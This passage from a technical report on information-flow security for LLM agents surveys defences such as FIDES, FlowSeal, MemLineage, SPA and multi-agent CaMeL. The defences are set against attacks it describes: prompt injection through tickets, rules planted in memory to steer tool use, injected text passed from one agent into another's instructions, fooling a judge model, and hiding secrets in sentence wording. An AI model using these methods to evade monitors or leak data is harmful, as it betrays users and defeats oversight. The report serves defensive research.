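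A password checker has to endorse the guess it receives, because the guess comes from an untrusted person and affects whether the checker reveals a match. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that earlier rules let faulty code elsewhere in the program supply the stored password as the guess, so someone who doesn't know the password can log in.

An agent can make this mistake even if the software has no bugs. Suppose the company changes a customer's delivery address if the customer quotes a code from their last invoice. The agent normally copies the code from the ticket to a form. The software endorses the form and compares the code with the customer's record. Ben writes a ticket in Ana's name and says his code is the one on file. The agent looks up Ana's code and enters it in the form. The codes match, and the company treats Ben's request as Ana's.

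*Transparent endorsement* prevents this by allowing a system to endorse information only if the people who provided it could have read it. The form combines Ben's ticket with Ana's record, so its labels are:

- Readers: {Ben, staff} ∩ {Ana, staff} = {staff}
- Writers: {Ben, staff} ∪ {staff} = {Ben, staff}

Ben is a possible writer but not a permitted reader, so the software does not endorse the form. If the software instead takes the code from the ticket before the agent opens any record, the permitted readers are Ben and the staff, so it allows the endorsement. Ben can then supply the right code only if he knows it.

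Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted message into a related one. They illustrate malleability with a sealed-bid auction in which Bob submits Alice's bid plus one. He wins without learning what she bid, because the auctioneer endorsed a bid that Bob could not have read.

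If someone might have influenced data they aren't allowed to read, nonmalleability rules out both releasing the data to them and endorsing their influence on it. This applies to the draft reply in the first section, which only staff may read and Ben might have influenced. The company therefore has to endorse what it needs from a ticket first, then consult confidential records, and then decide what to release. An agent that puts everything into one context mixes the ticket with the records before the company makes either decision. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program that passes their small programming language's checks is nonmalleable, but an agent that applies similar checks to its labels would need its own proof.

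### Microsoft's message-sending policy

Microsoft presents its sample policy for a messaging tool as an instance of robust declassification. When the agent tries to post to a channel, the policy works through these steps:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of channel members. If every member may read the content, allow the message.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, and list the IDs of the members who would gain access.

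The default is to deny the message, which matters if the software cannot complete a step, for example because the member list is unavailable.

Step 1 restricts who may release information to new readers, allowing only a context free of untrusted text to do so. The policy does not restrict what is released or when, so an agent in a trusted context may post a whole confidential file, not just one line from it.

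Step 3 is less robust than step 1. An injected instruction cannot send the message, but it can determine what the message is and trigger the approval prompt. If the person approves, the attacker has influenced both what the agent releases and whether it does so. The person is endorsing as well as declassifying, and needs enough information to do both. In the sample, the text the policy supplies for the prompt gives only the IDs of the new readers. Microsoft suggests that such prompts could also highlight where untrusted data came from and what data the message would share.

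Under this policy, the support agent would never pass at step 1, because every conversation begins with a ticket. Replies about a customer's own case would pass at step 2, and the email about the workaround would go to a person at step 3.

### Keeping untrusted text from the planner

The context can stay trusted if the ticket's text never enters it. The *dual-model pattern*, which Costa and colleagues credit to Willison, is one way to keep it out. The planner can call tools, but it leaves reading untrusted results to a *quarantined model* that cannot. The software stores each result in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.

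FIDES compares the label of each field in a tool result with the label of the context, and hides the field in a variable only if reading it would make the context more restricted. In one banking test, the planner could see the amounts and dates of recent transactions but not the untrusted subject lines. It flagged one large payment as suspicious and changed the account password as instructed. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

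When the planner passes a variable to a tool, the software inserts the variable's contents just before the call runs. The contents keep their own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted message body.

The company could handle a bug report like this:

1. The software stores the ticket's text in a variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model read the variable and answer, yes or no, whether the ticket reports a bug.
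3. The software stores the answer in a second variable, and the planner opens it.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model choose the affected part of the program from a fixed list of eight, and opens that answer too.
5. The planner examines that part of the code, looks for the bug and opens a pull request.

The software enforces the form of each answer through *constrained decoding*, which restricts the model to text that can still lead to a valid answer. A ticket that contains an instruction to delete a security check can change a no to a yes, but the instruction itself cannot reach the planner. But the planner then has to find the bug without the customer's description.

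The quarantined model can also write longer text, such as a summary, which the planner passes on without reading. This protects the planner but not the person who reads the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

Hiding text from the planner makes some tasks impossible. On AgentDojo, a planner that could never open a variable resisted every attack even without policy checks, but completed only 38% of the Slack tasks. FIDES, which can open variables, completed 64% of them without checks. The tests did not include constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks, so the FIDES results in the previous section do not show how well fixed answer types resist attack.

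### Counting bits

After step 3, the planner's context contains an answer that a stranger influenced, so a strict policy would still block the pull request. FIDES allows for a looser policy by adding the answer's type to its label. The types are in order of how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can let a consequential action depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement. When applied to secret data, the same method is a form of declassification.

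An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits.

| What the planner opens | The most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| One choice from a list of eight | 3 bits |
| 200 yes-or-no answers | 200 bits |
| One free-text answer | No useful bound |

A free-text answer of 500 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 8,300 bits, and a small fraction of that is enough for a complete instruction. In the bug-report example, a ticket has nine possible outcomes ("no bug" or one of the eight parts of the program), so it passes at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits to the planner. An error that the planner sees counts as another outcome, so a yes-or-no question that can fail this way carries up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

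A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal an entire secret. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers, so 54 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. The labels in FIDES do not record how many answers a context contains, because the join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no. A context with 200 such answers therefore has the same type as a context with one. A company that wants to limit the total information released would need a separate counter, for example of how many bits about each customer have gone to each destination.

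Even an exact count of bits does not measure harm. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection, as Costa and colleagues argue, but sometimes the answer itself is all the attacker needs. If the planner pays a refund whenever the quarantined model finds a complaint justified, a hostile ticket can trigger a payment by changing one bit, from no to yes. At £50 per refund, 200 such tickets would cost the company £10,000. A set of 200 satisfaction scores from one to eight carries three times as many bits but may only distort a chart. A one-bit secret, such as whether Ana's account is overdue, may likewise be exactly what someone wanted to find out.

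A bit limit therefore controls how precisely an outsider can steer the agent, and the company has to limit the damage separately. It can cap daily refunds, or base them on the warehouse's record of returned goods instead of what the customer says. If the planner itself is untrustworthy, neither the types nor the variables constrain it, because it chooses the questions and can open a harmful pull request whatever the answers are.

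### A person as the declassifier

Whether a reply reveals too much about Ben's case depends on its content, not just its type. The usual solution is to have a person approve the reply. Frequent approval requests cause the problems described in the first section, and even a rare request can be a poor safeguard if it is badly designed.

A manager's approval determines *who* releases information and *where*. As with the two agents that Dongol compares, it determines *what* is released only if it covers the exact message.

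The prompt can mislead the manager if the agent writes its description, because a hostile ticket may have influenced what the agent wrote. A message containing Ben's address could then appear under the heading "standard workaround". Ordinary code can write a more reliable prompt from the labels, stating that the message draws on Ben's case and that Ana does not currently have access to it. An injected instruction cannot change those facts, but the manager still has to read the message and notice what is wrong with it.

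### A model as the declassifier

A second model could read every message without getting tired. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this in September 2026 with a system called FlowSeal. It protects personal agents against people who try to obtain private records through ordinary-looking requests. In their main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She has three ways to get it:

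- She creates a shared page about the case and invites the agent to fill in its section.
- She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements it leaves are the true ones.
- She sends a message telling the agent to reply only "completed", while a separate shared page asks for the details.

The researchers first tried these attacks on an agent protected only by instructions to check the sender's identity and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. The attacks obtained 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the private items, respectively. The instructions applied to requests for information, but the agent often failed to recognise these tasks as such requests.

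FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner and uses ordinary code to intercept every attempt to write or share something, so it does not depend on the agent to recognise a request. The code allows messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks messages to recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, it sends the relevant private records and the proposed text to a separate model, the judge, which returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". The judge does not receive the conversation, and it gives no explanation because an explanation could reveal something about the records.

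With FlowSeal, the three attacks obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% of the private items. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% under the instructions alone. Shim and colleagues also prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly returns "safe". The guarantee therefore depends on the judge, and the researchers tested its effect on the first attack. Leakage rose from 0.5% to 24.9% when they made the judge approve everything, not far below the 28.4% they measured without the interceptor. When the judge blocked everything, leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks.

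The judge is instructed to return "safe" only if the text contains nothing derived from a protected record, so it corrects labels that were too cautious but does not decide whether a release would be a good idea. It would let the support agent send Ana a general apology after reading Ben's notes, but it should block the workaround. For a deliberate release, FlowSeal's agent must ask the owner for consent. In tests where the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, only 32.7% of the items reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. FlowSeal is therefore better evidence that a model can reduce overtainting than that it can handle deliberate exceptions.

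Isolating the judge from the conversation seems to help. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the researchers repeated the deletion attack against another defence, whose judge took the agent's activity into account. The attacker's page described the exchange as coordination of medical treatment, and the judge accepted this. The attack obtained 34.7% of the items, compared with none under FlowSeal.

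However, the isolation is incomplete because the judge must read the proposed text. A hostile ticket could persuade the agent to include an instruction in its reply telling the judge to return "safe". Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their study, so their results do not show how FlowSeal would perform against it. They report that the judge sometimes misses paraphrased information, and they expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. FlowSeal also released a health detail that nobody had registered as a protected record.

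A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. The deletion attack obtained at least one item in 2.4% of runs against FlowSeal. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would need about 29 tickets for an even chance of success, and anyone can submit that many. The company could count the blocked messages for each customer and have a person review the account after the first few.

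## Paths through memory and other agents

Taint tracking follows data through one run, but the support agent's notes outlast the run that produced them. When the agent saves a note, the software must save the note's label too, and return it whenever any agent reads the note. If the memory keeps only text, it loses the label, and the note looks like the company's own work because the company's agent wrote it. Step 5 of the FIDES loop labels everything a tool writes, but Ouyang and Hou (2026) argue in *Memlineage* that planners of this kind do not keep the label once a model's summary goes into memory.

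### One ticket's route to the dashboard

Suppose Ben reports that file imports fail. He adds a line "for your records" claiming that everyone who reported this fault has since confirmed the fix. The agent answers him and saves the note "Failed imports: customers confirm fixed." That night the reporting agent reads the note and takes failed imports off the dashboard's list of open problems, so the managers see no reason to assign an engineer.

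| Step | Label if the memory keeps only text | Label if the memory keeps labels |
|---|---|---|
| The support agent reads Ben's ticket | untrusted | untrusted |
| It saves the note | none saved | untrusted |
| The reporting agent reads the note | trusted | untrusted |
| It updates the dashboard | trusted, so the update goes through | untrusted, so a policy can stop it |

Ben's ticket contains no command, so a filter that looks for injected instructions could easily miss it. The note can also do harm more than once. If Ana reports a failed import on Thursday, the support agent may find the note and tell her the problem is fixed instead of opening a pull request.

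*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that routine saving was enough to move misleading content from an agent's short-term context into its long-term memory, even when nobody told the agent to keep it. The content then affected later sessions.

### How strongly a stored instruction steers an agent

A stored instruction can be more dangerous than a stored falsehood, because the planner reads it while choosing tools. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call planting such an instruction a memory control-flow attack. They used ordinary conversation to get a rule such as "always use tool X" into an agent's memory, then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a harmless task, so only the memory could carry the rule over. Each tool had a safe and a risky version, and the rule favoured the risky one.

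The attack rate was zero when memory was empty or held only harmless notes. With the rule in memory, agents used the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and toolkit. Rules that changed the order of steps, for example by moving a transfer ahead of its audit, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. The effect lasted more than 30 rounds. When the researchers corrected an agent in conversation, it returned to the risky tool once a later task caused it to retrieve the rule again.

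Adding 100 harmless notes barely weakened the attack, which still worked in at least 91.7% of trials. Summarising conversations before saving them helped more, because only 61% to 64% of the summaries kept the rule. When a summary did keep it, the attack always succeeded.

The default setup favoured the attacker, since the agent's instructions told it to put stored preferences ahead of its usual guidelines. Without that instruction, the attack still succeeded in at least 94.4% of trials. The three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But an agent should follow a preference that its user really expressed, and without labels in memory it cannot reliably tell whose preference it is reading.

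Xu and colleagues also tried storing developers' rules separately from users' preferences and telling the agent that the rules take priority. With this defence, the attack rate ranged from 2.8% to 100% across models and toolkits. The defence relies on the model to follow the priority, whereas labels let ordinary code enforce it.

### Labels and lineage for each entry

The company can keep track of stored text in four steps:

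1. Save a label with each entry, in a form that the agent cannot edit.
2. Record the entry's *lineage*, meaning the earlier entries and outside documents that went into it.
3. Restore the label when an agent retrieves the entry, and join it with the label of the context.
4. Check the restored label before any consequential action.

In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later. The tracking software saves its labels with the memory and reloads them for the second session.

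Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, carries out all four steps. It attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry, so nobody can change the text or the label unnoticed. A signature shows who wrote an entry but not where its content came from, so the support agent's note about failed imports would still have a valid one. The lineage records where the content came from.

MemLineage gives each entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside), with 1 and 2 for derived entries that are trusted and untrusted. For each parent p of a new entry c, it estimates a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much p influenced c. The new entry's level is

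trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where τ is a threshold that the company chooses. So an entry is as untrusted as the worst parent that influenced it appreciably. If every link in a chain from an outside document has a weight above τ, each entry passes an untrusted level to the next, and the last one is untrusted however long the chain is.

The guarantee fails if one weight is too low, because an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that grows less confident at each step, with weights 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1):

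| Link in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With τ = 0.3, the label lasts through four links and disappears at the fifth. If the reporting agent wrote each week's summary from the previous one, Ben's claim could become trusted in about five weeks without Ben doing anything more. The company can avoid this by giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1, but then many entries that had no real influence on a note will taint it.

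Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with scripted attacks and no live model. All three kinds of attack succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often attacks on real agents would succeed. In a small test with live models, an outside document went into memory in one session and could trigger an email in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

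Lineage also depends on complete records. When the researchers had an agent save a derived note without recording its untrusted parent, MemLineage treated the note as trusted and allowed the action. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, but it also blocks legitimate reminders that a user saved directly.

Some untrusted notes are true and useful, so the company needs a way to endorse them. In the *PerMIT* (2026) design, no operation can change an entry's label. Instead, the software displays the untrusted text and, if the check accepts it, copies exactly that text into a new trusted entry. The confirmation is a single event that an auditor can find later. A staff member who confirmed the note about failed imports without investigating it would still put a false claim on the dashboard with a trusted label.

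Lineage also helps with cleanup. Deleting Ben's original note does not remove the summaries that repeat it. For this reason, *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, counts sessions that retrieve the original entry separately from sessions that retrieve later entries with the same content. The same records help when the agent itself is the suspect. If the company found that a faulty model had been writing notes since March, it could use the signatures to find those notes and the lineage to find everything derived from them.

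### Checking a note before it is stored

The influence graph can help decide which notes to check before they enter the memory. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) scores each proposed entry partly by its *attack radius*, the share of a system's components that it could affect directly or through others. The score also reflects who submitted the entry, what that person may access and how risky the content seems. Fixed rules then accept the entry, send it to a person or quarantine it.

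The radius depends on where the search starts, and MemSentry starts from the components that an entry names. A note about the dashboard would have a radius of 1/11 in the support deployment, because no arrow leaves the dashboard. But both agents read the memory, and a search that starts from the memory follows the original arrows to eight of the eleven components, including the memory itself. The larger figure is safer because an agent may use a note for something not mentioned in it.

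Roy and Basu report that MemSentry quarantined every external attack in their tests. It did so because its rule quarantines anything from an unverified outside source, whatever it contains. If an agent's work consists of handling strangers' tickets, this rule would keep most of the useful information out of its memory.

### SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) describes a planner that writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The software checks the plan's labels, including those that come from if-statements and loops, and then runs the plan unchanged. It stores each result's value with its label and a description that the planner wrote before seeing the value, and the planner can reuse stored results without reading them.

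Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. On Tuesday the planner sees that an invoice is available but doesn't see its text, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot alter the plan. When the plan runs, it retrieves the invoice along with Monday's label, which marks the invoice as untrusted. If an attacker has changed the account number, the policy can still block the payment, because it forbids sending money to an account taken from untrusted data.

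Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano as the planner and did 949 attack runs for each configuration.

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | on | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
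| Several requests | on | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack, so the label checks had almost nothing left to stop. The remaining 0.2% was two runs, which AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

These attacks are also a weak test of memory. When the researchers let the planner read stored values, attack success rose only to 0.6%, and they acknowledge that most of the injected instructions never became part of a later plan. The results therefore provide little evidence about rules written specifically to stay in memory and take effect later, like those of Xu and colleagues.

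The downside is much clearer. The label checks rejected about 45% of the plans in the test with several requests, usually because a legitimate task needed to act on outside data. Hiding the stored text from the planner did much less harm. With the label checks off, letting the planner read that text raised completion by only 3.4 percentage points. With the checks on, later plans still retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

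### How memory spreads taint

A new conversation clears the labels that built up in the last one, but retrieval can bring them straight back. Suppose staff have confirmed most of the notes in the support agent's memory, and a share p of them remains untrusted. If the agent retrieves k notes independently, the chance that all of them are trusted is (1 − p)^k. For ten notes:

| Untrusted share of the memory | Chance that the context stays clean |
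|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Confirming 95% of the notes therefore still leaves four conversations in ten untrusted from the moment the agent consults its memory.

The untrusted share also grows by itself as the agent writes new notes from old ones. A note that draws on ten others is untrusted if any of them is, so when 5% of notes are untrusted, about 40% of new notes will be. If the memory starts with 1,000 notes and the agent adds 300 such notes, the untrusted share rises from 5% to nearly 20%, and the chance of a clean context falls to about 11%. These figures assume that notes are retrieved independently, but a real search returns notes on similar subjects, so untrusted notes may cluster in a few conversations and leave more of the others clean. An attacker, however, can write a ticket that matches common searches to reach more conversations.

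If the whole memory had a single label, one untrusted note would taint everything in it, so *AgentKernel* (2026) recommends labelling each entry separately. It also keeps each agent's memory private unless someone deliberately shares it.

The company can also check each argument of a call instead of relying on the label of the whole context. A scripted test by Ouyang and Hou included 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. Checking the whole context blocked all 13 actions, while checking each argument blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still allowed nine actions, in some cases after replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted record. For example, a payment could go through if the recipient came from a trusted bill, even with a hostile note in the same context. However, a hostile note could still influence whether the agent makes the call.

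### When one agent instructs another

Text can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another. Suppose the support agent sends a coding agent the message "Fix this bug:" followed by the customer's description. The coding agent treats the whole message as its user's request, including any instructions the customer wrote.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) studies this problem in agents that use a design called CaMeL. In CaMeL, the planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program before any tool runs. Tool results go into the program's variables, and a quarantined model reads them where necessary, as in the dual-model pattern. An interpreter runs the program and records which values depend on which, so it can enforce policies on what each tool receives.

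Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan derived only from the user's request and other trusted information.

They then built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. A coordinator could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The attack worked as follows:

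1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planner never saw them, so its program was the same as it would have been without the attack.
2. The coordinator's quarantined model summarised the records, and the planted instruction survived in the summary. The coordinator's program did not change either.
3. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into a message telling the notification agent to send it to Julie.
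4. The notification agent's planner read the message as a trusted request and wrote a program with two steps, one to message Julie and one to email the outside address.

Each agent followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's request, yet the system sent private data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

Protecting each agent still stops attacks that must take over an agent directly. In another test, five attempts to use hostile public data to make a database agent open a private database all failed.

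### Why the guarantees do not combine

The three-agent system is an instance of a general result. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent can call the agents below it as tools. They make two assumptions about what users might ask for:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes it call the first and then the second, with an argument that depends on the first result. The two may be the same tool, and agents below it count as tools.

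A system of two or more agents arranged in a tree lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own. Suppose agent A has such a tool. Since the tree has at least two agents, A has another agent directly above or below it. If there is an agent below A, some request makes A call the tool and put the result into an instruction to that agent, whose plan then depends on untrusted data. If there is an agent above A, some request makes that agent get the result from A and put it into a second instruction to A, so A's plan depends on untrusted data.

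The proof shows that a dangerous request exists, not that every request is dangerous. The result would not apply to a company whose agents exchange only fixed commands, because the second assumption would be false. If agents exchange free text, that assumption is hard to rule out.

The same thing can happen within one agent, as with the chains of MCP tools. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) examines *skills*, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular jobs. In its example, one skill backs up passwords and keys to a shared folder, and another uploads recent files from that folder when it prepares a support request. An injected instruction can make the agent run one after the other and publish the keys. The researchers found and confirmed two such combinations among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories.

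### A separate channel for data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it does not. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator would have to write "Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack" and put the summary in a variable. The notification agent's program opens the variable only when it runs, after the agent's planner has finished, and the variable keeps its record of where the data came from.

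This restores the guarantee for the whole tree. The user's request determines the top agent's program, which determines the possible messages to the agents below it, and so on down the tree. Replacing every call to an agent with that agent's own program gives one large plan, written without any influence from untrusted text.

To measure the effect, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each setup, without adding policies on what data the tools could receive. The columns show results for no protection, CaMeL on each agent, and the separate channel.

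| Model | Attacks that succeeded: none / each agent / channel | Tasks completed: none / each agent / channel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |
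| Average | 12.9% / 0.2% / 0.0% | 67.6% / 44.1% / 35.5% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner must commit to a plan before it sees any data. If a result shows that another step is needed, the program cannot add one. Stronger models anticipate more of these cases. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack. On the tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with either defence. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, the separate channel lowered the two strongest models' scores by less than one point on average beyond the drop from CaMeL, but it lowered GPT-4.1's score by another 16 points.

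The gap between 0.2% and 0.0% is nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, and in all nine, hostile text crossed from one agent into another's instructions. Even nine attacks matter when weighed against the lost tasks, because a guarantee has to hold for every request and every hostile text, so a single success disproves it. The attack rate is only an average over the runs in a benchmark. Laundering works only if one agent pastes the hostile text into another's instructions and the second agent obeys it, and every run in which this doesn't happen lowers the average. The average may therefore understate the risk from an attacker, who doesn't choose tickets at random.

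Zero successes in 949 runs does not prove safety either, because the true rate for a model could still be as high as 0.4%, close to the rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro *without* the separate channel. The argument about what the interpreter rejects is a better reason to trust the repair, but it assumes that the interpreter detects every dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter inherits a flaw from CaMeL and can miss some implicit flows. Even a perfect interpreter would let untrusted data determine which branch of the plan runs. It also would not restrain a coordinator that is itself at fault, because the agents below the coordinator accept its messages as trusted requests.

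The repair also covers only agents that call each other in a tree. The support agent never calls the reporting agent, and Ben's claim travels between them through shared memory. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, concludes that security depends on how an attacker's influence crosses boundaries like the one between these agents, and on what it can still reach afterwards. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that at all such boundaries, information should not become more trusted just because it has moved to another agent.

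When this is applied to the memory, the reporting agent plans its nightly report before reading any notes and handles each note as data with its stored label. An instruction in Ben's ticket then cannot change what the agent does. His false claim can still change a figure, but the label stays with that figure, so the dashboard can show managers that the figure is based on a customer's unconfirmed claim.

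## Where the method fails for natural language

Information-flow theory was first applied to ordinary programs, in which each line of code lists the values it uses. An agent's central step is instead a call to a language model, which takes in and produces prose. This difference causes several problems, most with only partial remedies.

### Every word in the context may matter

In the line `total = price + tax`, the total depends only on the price and the tax, so its label is the join of their labels. A language model instead converts its whole prompt into numbers, combines them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any input token may therefore influence any output token. If labels must capture every possible influence, almost everything the model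 writes has to be marked.

Most of these influences are tiny. If the word "kindly" in Ben's ticket raises the probability that the agent opens a pull request from 10.00% to 10.01%, probabilistic noninterference fails, even though the word changes the outcome in only about one ticket in 10,000. A hostile instruction that raises the probability to 90% violates the same property, and the pull request gets the same label in both cases.

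The lack of separation also explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC post from the first section, David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

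One response is to assume that any text the model reads could have influenced it harmfully. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While handling Ben's ticket, the support agent could look up Ben's orders and report a bug, as Ben can, but it could not open Ana's record or propose a change to the code. The rule doesn't require knowing which words influenced the model. It also limits the harm from the agent's own mistakes, but it prevents the agent from fixing the bugs customers report.

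Another response, covered in the next section, is to estimate how strongly each part of the context influenced an output. This can distinguish the word "kindly" from the hostile instruction, but someone has to decide how much influence is small enough to ignore.

### Meaning survives rewording

Software could instead search the agent's output for the information it is tracking. This works when the agent copies text exactly, but agents constantly summarise, translate and rephrase. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent*, hidden text on a web page instructs a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in an analyst's style. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's wording. Searching the agent's input for forbidden phrases has the same weakness, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

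*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines the records of finished runs for three classes of flow.

| Class | How the source affects a later action | Example in the support deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Its content appears in the action, possibly reworded | A workaround from Ben's case appears in an email to Ana |
| Implicit | It changes which action the agent takes, but its content does not appear | An angry ticket gets the standard apology instead of the standard refusal |
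| Delayed | It stays in storage and affects an action in a later session | Ben's claim about failed imports changes that night's dashboard |

A delayed flow is also either explicit or implicit, but it needs its own class because a tracker will miss it unless the label was saved with the data.

NeuroTaint looks for explicit flows with four checks. The first adds a random code to each source and searches later actions for it. The second measures how much wording the source and the action share. The third compares their meanings using an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts mean similar things. The fourth splits long sources into pieces and compares each one separately, because one hostile sentence has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

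The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source was meant to influence the action. The table groups these 200 flows by the main evidence needed to detect them.

| Evidence | Flows | Share that NeuroTaint found |
|---|---|---|
| The random code | 15 | 100% |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% |
| Similarity to one piece of a long source | 15 | 100% |
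| Whether the action depends on the source | 40 | 92.5% |

Only 60 of the 200 flows could be found from the code or shared wording, so a tool that only matches text would probably have missed most of the rest. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were in the similar-meaning group, where repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had left too little resemblance to the source. A lower threshold would catch more of these flows but add to the 16 false alarms, most of which were actions that concerned the same subject as the source but did not come from it. The same researchers designed NeuroTaint and the benchmark, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

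Labels on the whole context avoid this problem. If the agent reads Ben's note and writes a summary in French, the join gives the summary the note's label without comparing the two texts. The company must therefore choose between labels that mark too much and comparisons that miss some flows. Labels are better for blocking actions, because a missed flow could leak a secret, while comparisons are more useful for auditing, because they help an investigator find which of many possible sources mattered.

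### A choice can carry a secret

Implicit flows are a harder problem because there may be nothing in the content to find. FIDES's guarantee, explicit secrecy, does not cover them. If an agent makes n free choices among k options, it can produce kⁿ different sequences, which can carry n × log₂ k bits:

- Ten choices among 16 tools: 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits
- 50 sentences with four natural wordings each: 50 × log₂ 4 = 100 bits

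Forty bits are enough to encode any 12-digit number. A 16-digit card number needs 54 bits, so it would fit in the wording of 27 sentences. The first sentence of a reply might carry two of those bits:

| Wording | Bits |
|---|---|
| Thanks for your message. | 00 |
| Thank you for getting in touch. | 01 |
| Thanks for writing to us. | 10 |
| Thank you for contacting us. | 11 |

A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of these sentences.

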